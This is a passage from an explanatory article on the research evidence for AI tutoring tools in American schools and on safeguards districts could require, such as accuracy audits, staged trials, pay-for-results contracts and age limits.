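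About 3% of the papers can show whether AI changed an outcome. The share was 2.4% in March and is 3.7% among the papers added since, so researchers are still publishing about 26 weaker papers for every strong one. Five of the new studies tested tools that students use in American schools, whereas the March edition had none. The Stanford researchers caution against generalizing the findings broadly across American schools.

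*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that students in these studies generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The March edition found mixed results for students' use of AI and more promise in teachers' use. That fits New York's decision to let teachers keep using AI to plan lessons, but not to grade.

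The review is less helpful on achievement gaps. The March edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) described AI's effect on equity as largely unexamined. Many of the newer studies may also be too small to compare weak and strong students reliably, a common problem in trials that have attempted the comparison. The collection stops at June, so it leaves out the Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, which appeared in August.

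Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, can mislead officials. Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, reports on a review that found fatal flaws in recently published meta-analyses that had rated AI in education highly. A district that relied on them would have adopted the tools with more confidence than the research justified.

The growing number of strong studies is a reason to wait a little, because officials will probably know a good deal more in a year. It is a weaker reason to wait for a final answer. A trial takes a year or more to run and publish, and developers replace their models within months, so there will always be a newer model that no trial has tested.

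### What buyers could demand

The current bans will end or come up for renewal in 2027, when the districts will need rules for choosing tools. People have proposed four main safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by proficiency, before purchase | Tools that misread or misjudge weak students' work more often | Students who ignore the tool, copy from it or can't follow a correct hint |
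| Staged trials | A loss or unequal gain over the trial, whatever the cause | Changes in later versions, and differences too small for the trial to detect |
| Payment for results | Tools that students ignore | Progress that would have happened anyway, and students too far behind to reach the target |
| Limits by age | Harm to young children from AI at school | Older students who are behind, and use at home |

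Lucy and colleagues want developers and researchers to audit tools before schools use them, and to report whether a model can detect when a student needs help and whether it works equally well for students at different levels of proficiency. Such audits would be fairly cheap. If a tool reads 90% of strong students' answers correctly and 84% of weak students' answers, a test of about 1,000 answers from each group would measure the 6-point gap to within about 3 points. A buyer could require a new test after every update, while trials would be too slow to repeat that often.

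The buyer should also set a minimum accuracy for struggling students, because a developer could otherwise close the gap by making the tool read everyone's work equally badly. The answers used in the test should come from students grouped by earlier scores, and the buyer should keep them secret so that developers can't train on them. Even a perfect result would not show whether the tool helps students learn. The Maryland assistant might have passed the test, but students in the courses that used it still got lower grades.

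A staged trial would have a better chance of detecting that kind of harm. A district can choose half its schools at random to start with the tool and let the others follow a year later if it works. The waiting schools serve as a comparison group, which a district doesn't have if it buys the tool for every school at once. Researchers did something similar in Tennessee by choosing grades at random within schools.

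Detecting a modest difference in how much AI tutors help weak and strong students takes thousands of students, so a small district would have to join with others. Any district should also decide in advance what result would make it stop. Otherwise, once it has trained its teachers, it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

Jacobson reports that in 2024 Duval County, Florida, signed a $100,000 contract with Amira and tied half the money to students' progress. The contract covered about 2,600 children in grades 2 to 4 who were reading below grade level. More than 1,200 met their goals for reading aloud fluently, which exceeded the contract's expectations. About 500 made gains on state tests and about 300 reached the proficient level, but the county's summary doesn't show whether those results met the targets.

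The contract was right to cover only struggling readers, because the company couldn't earn the money by helping strong ones. But only about $19 a child was at stake, and without a comparison group the county may have paid for progress the children would have made anyway. Setting a goal also encourages a company to concentrate on children just short of it. A contract could correct this by paying more for gains by children who started further behind.

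The contract also has to specify whose results count. In Utah, only about 3% of the at-risk children used Amira as recommended. A state that paid for results among that 3% could reward a product that did nothing for the other 97%. Paying for the average gain of all the children offered the tool would avoid this and give the company a reason to find out why children don't log on.

Limits by age are the simplest to enforce on school devices. Mamdani compared AI to a stove, which a six-year-old is too young to use but a 16-year-old can learn to handle. Some research supports this idea. *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* (Langreo, 2026) describes a new Harvard resource on age-appropriate use, based on the finding that AI's effects can differ with a child's age and the skills the child is developing. The Sierra Leone trial found a gain in grade 8 but not in grade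 7, though it had too few grade 7 classes to put much weight on that result.

However, age is a poor guide to proficiency. A 15-year-old who can't add fractions may be no better at spotting a wrong explanation of fractions than an 11-year-old with the same difficulty. Under New York's rules, she may use an AI tutor for mathematics if her high school joins the pilot, while an eighth-grader who is excellent at mathematics may not. The 15-year-old will probably also need more supervision than her classmates. The rules require a trained teacher to be present, but that teacher may have a whole class to watch.

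Most schools are too small to insist on any of this, and developers have little reason to measure what buyers don't ask about. Chris Agnew, who runs Stanford's AI Hub, argues in Getting Down to Facts' *Chris Agnew on AI and the Future of Schooling* that states should identify promising uses and fund them so that companies build products for them. An expert told Education Week (2026) that restrictions can also push companies to remove the most problematic features from their products.

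Companies can also pressure schools to adopt AI. In November 2026, Yu (2026) reported in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* that Google would not let schools use its search engine unless they opted in to using AI. The Los Angeles school district, which had a year-long block on generative AI, said it was reviewing the announcement.
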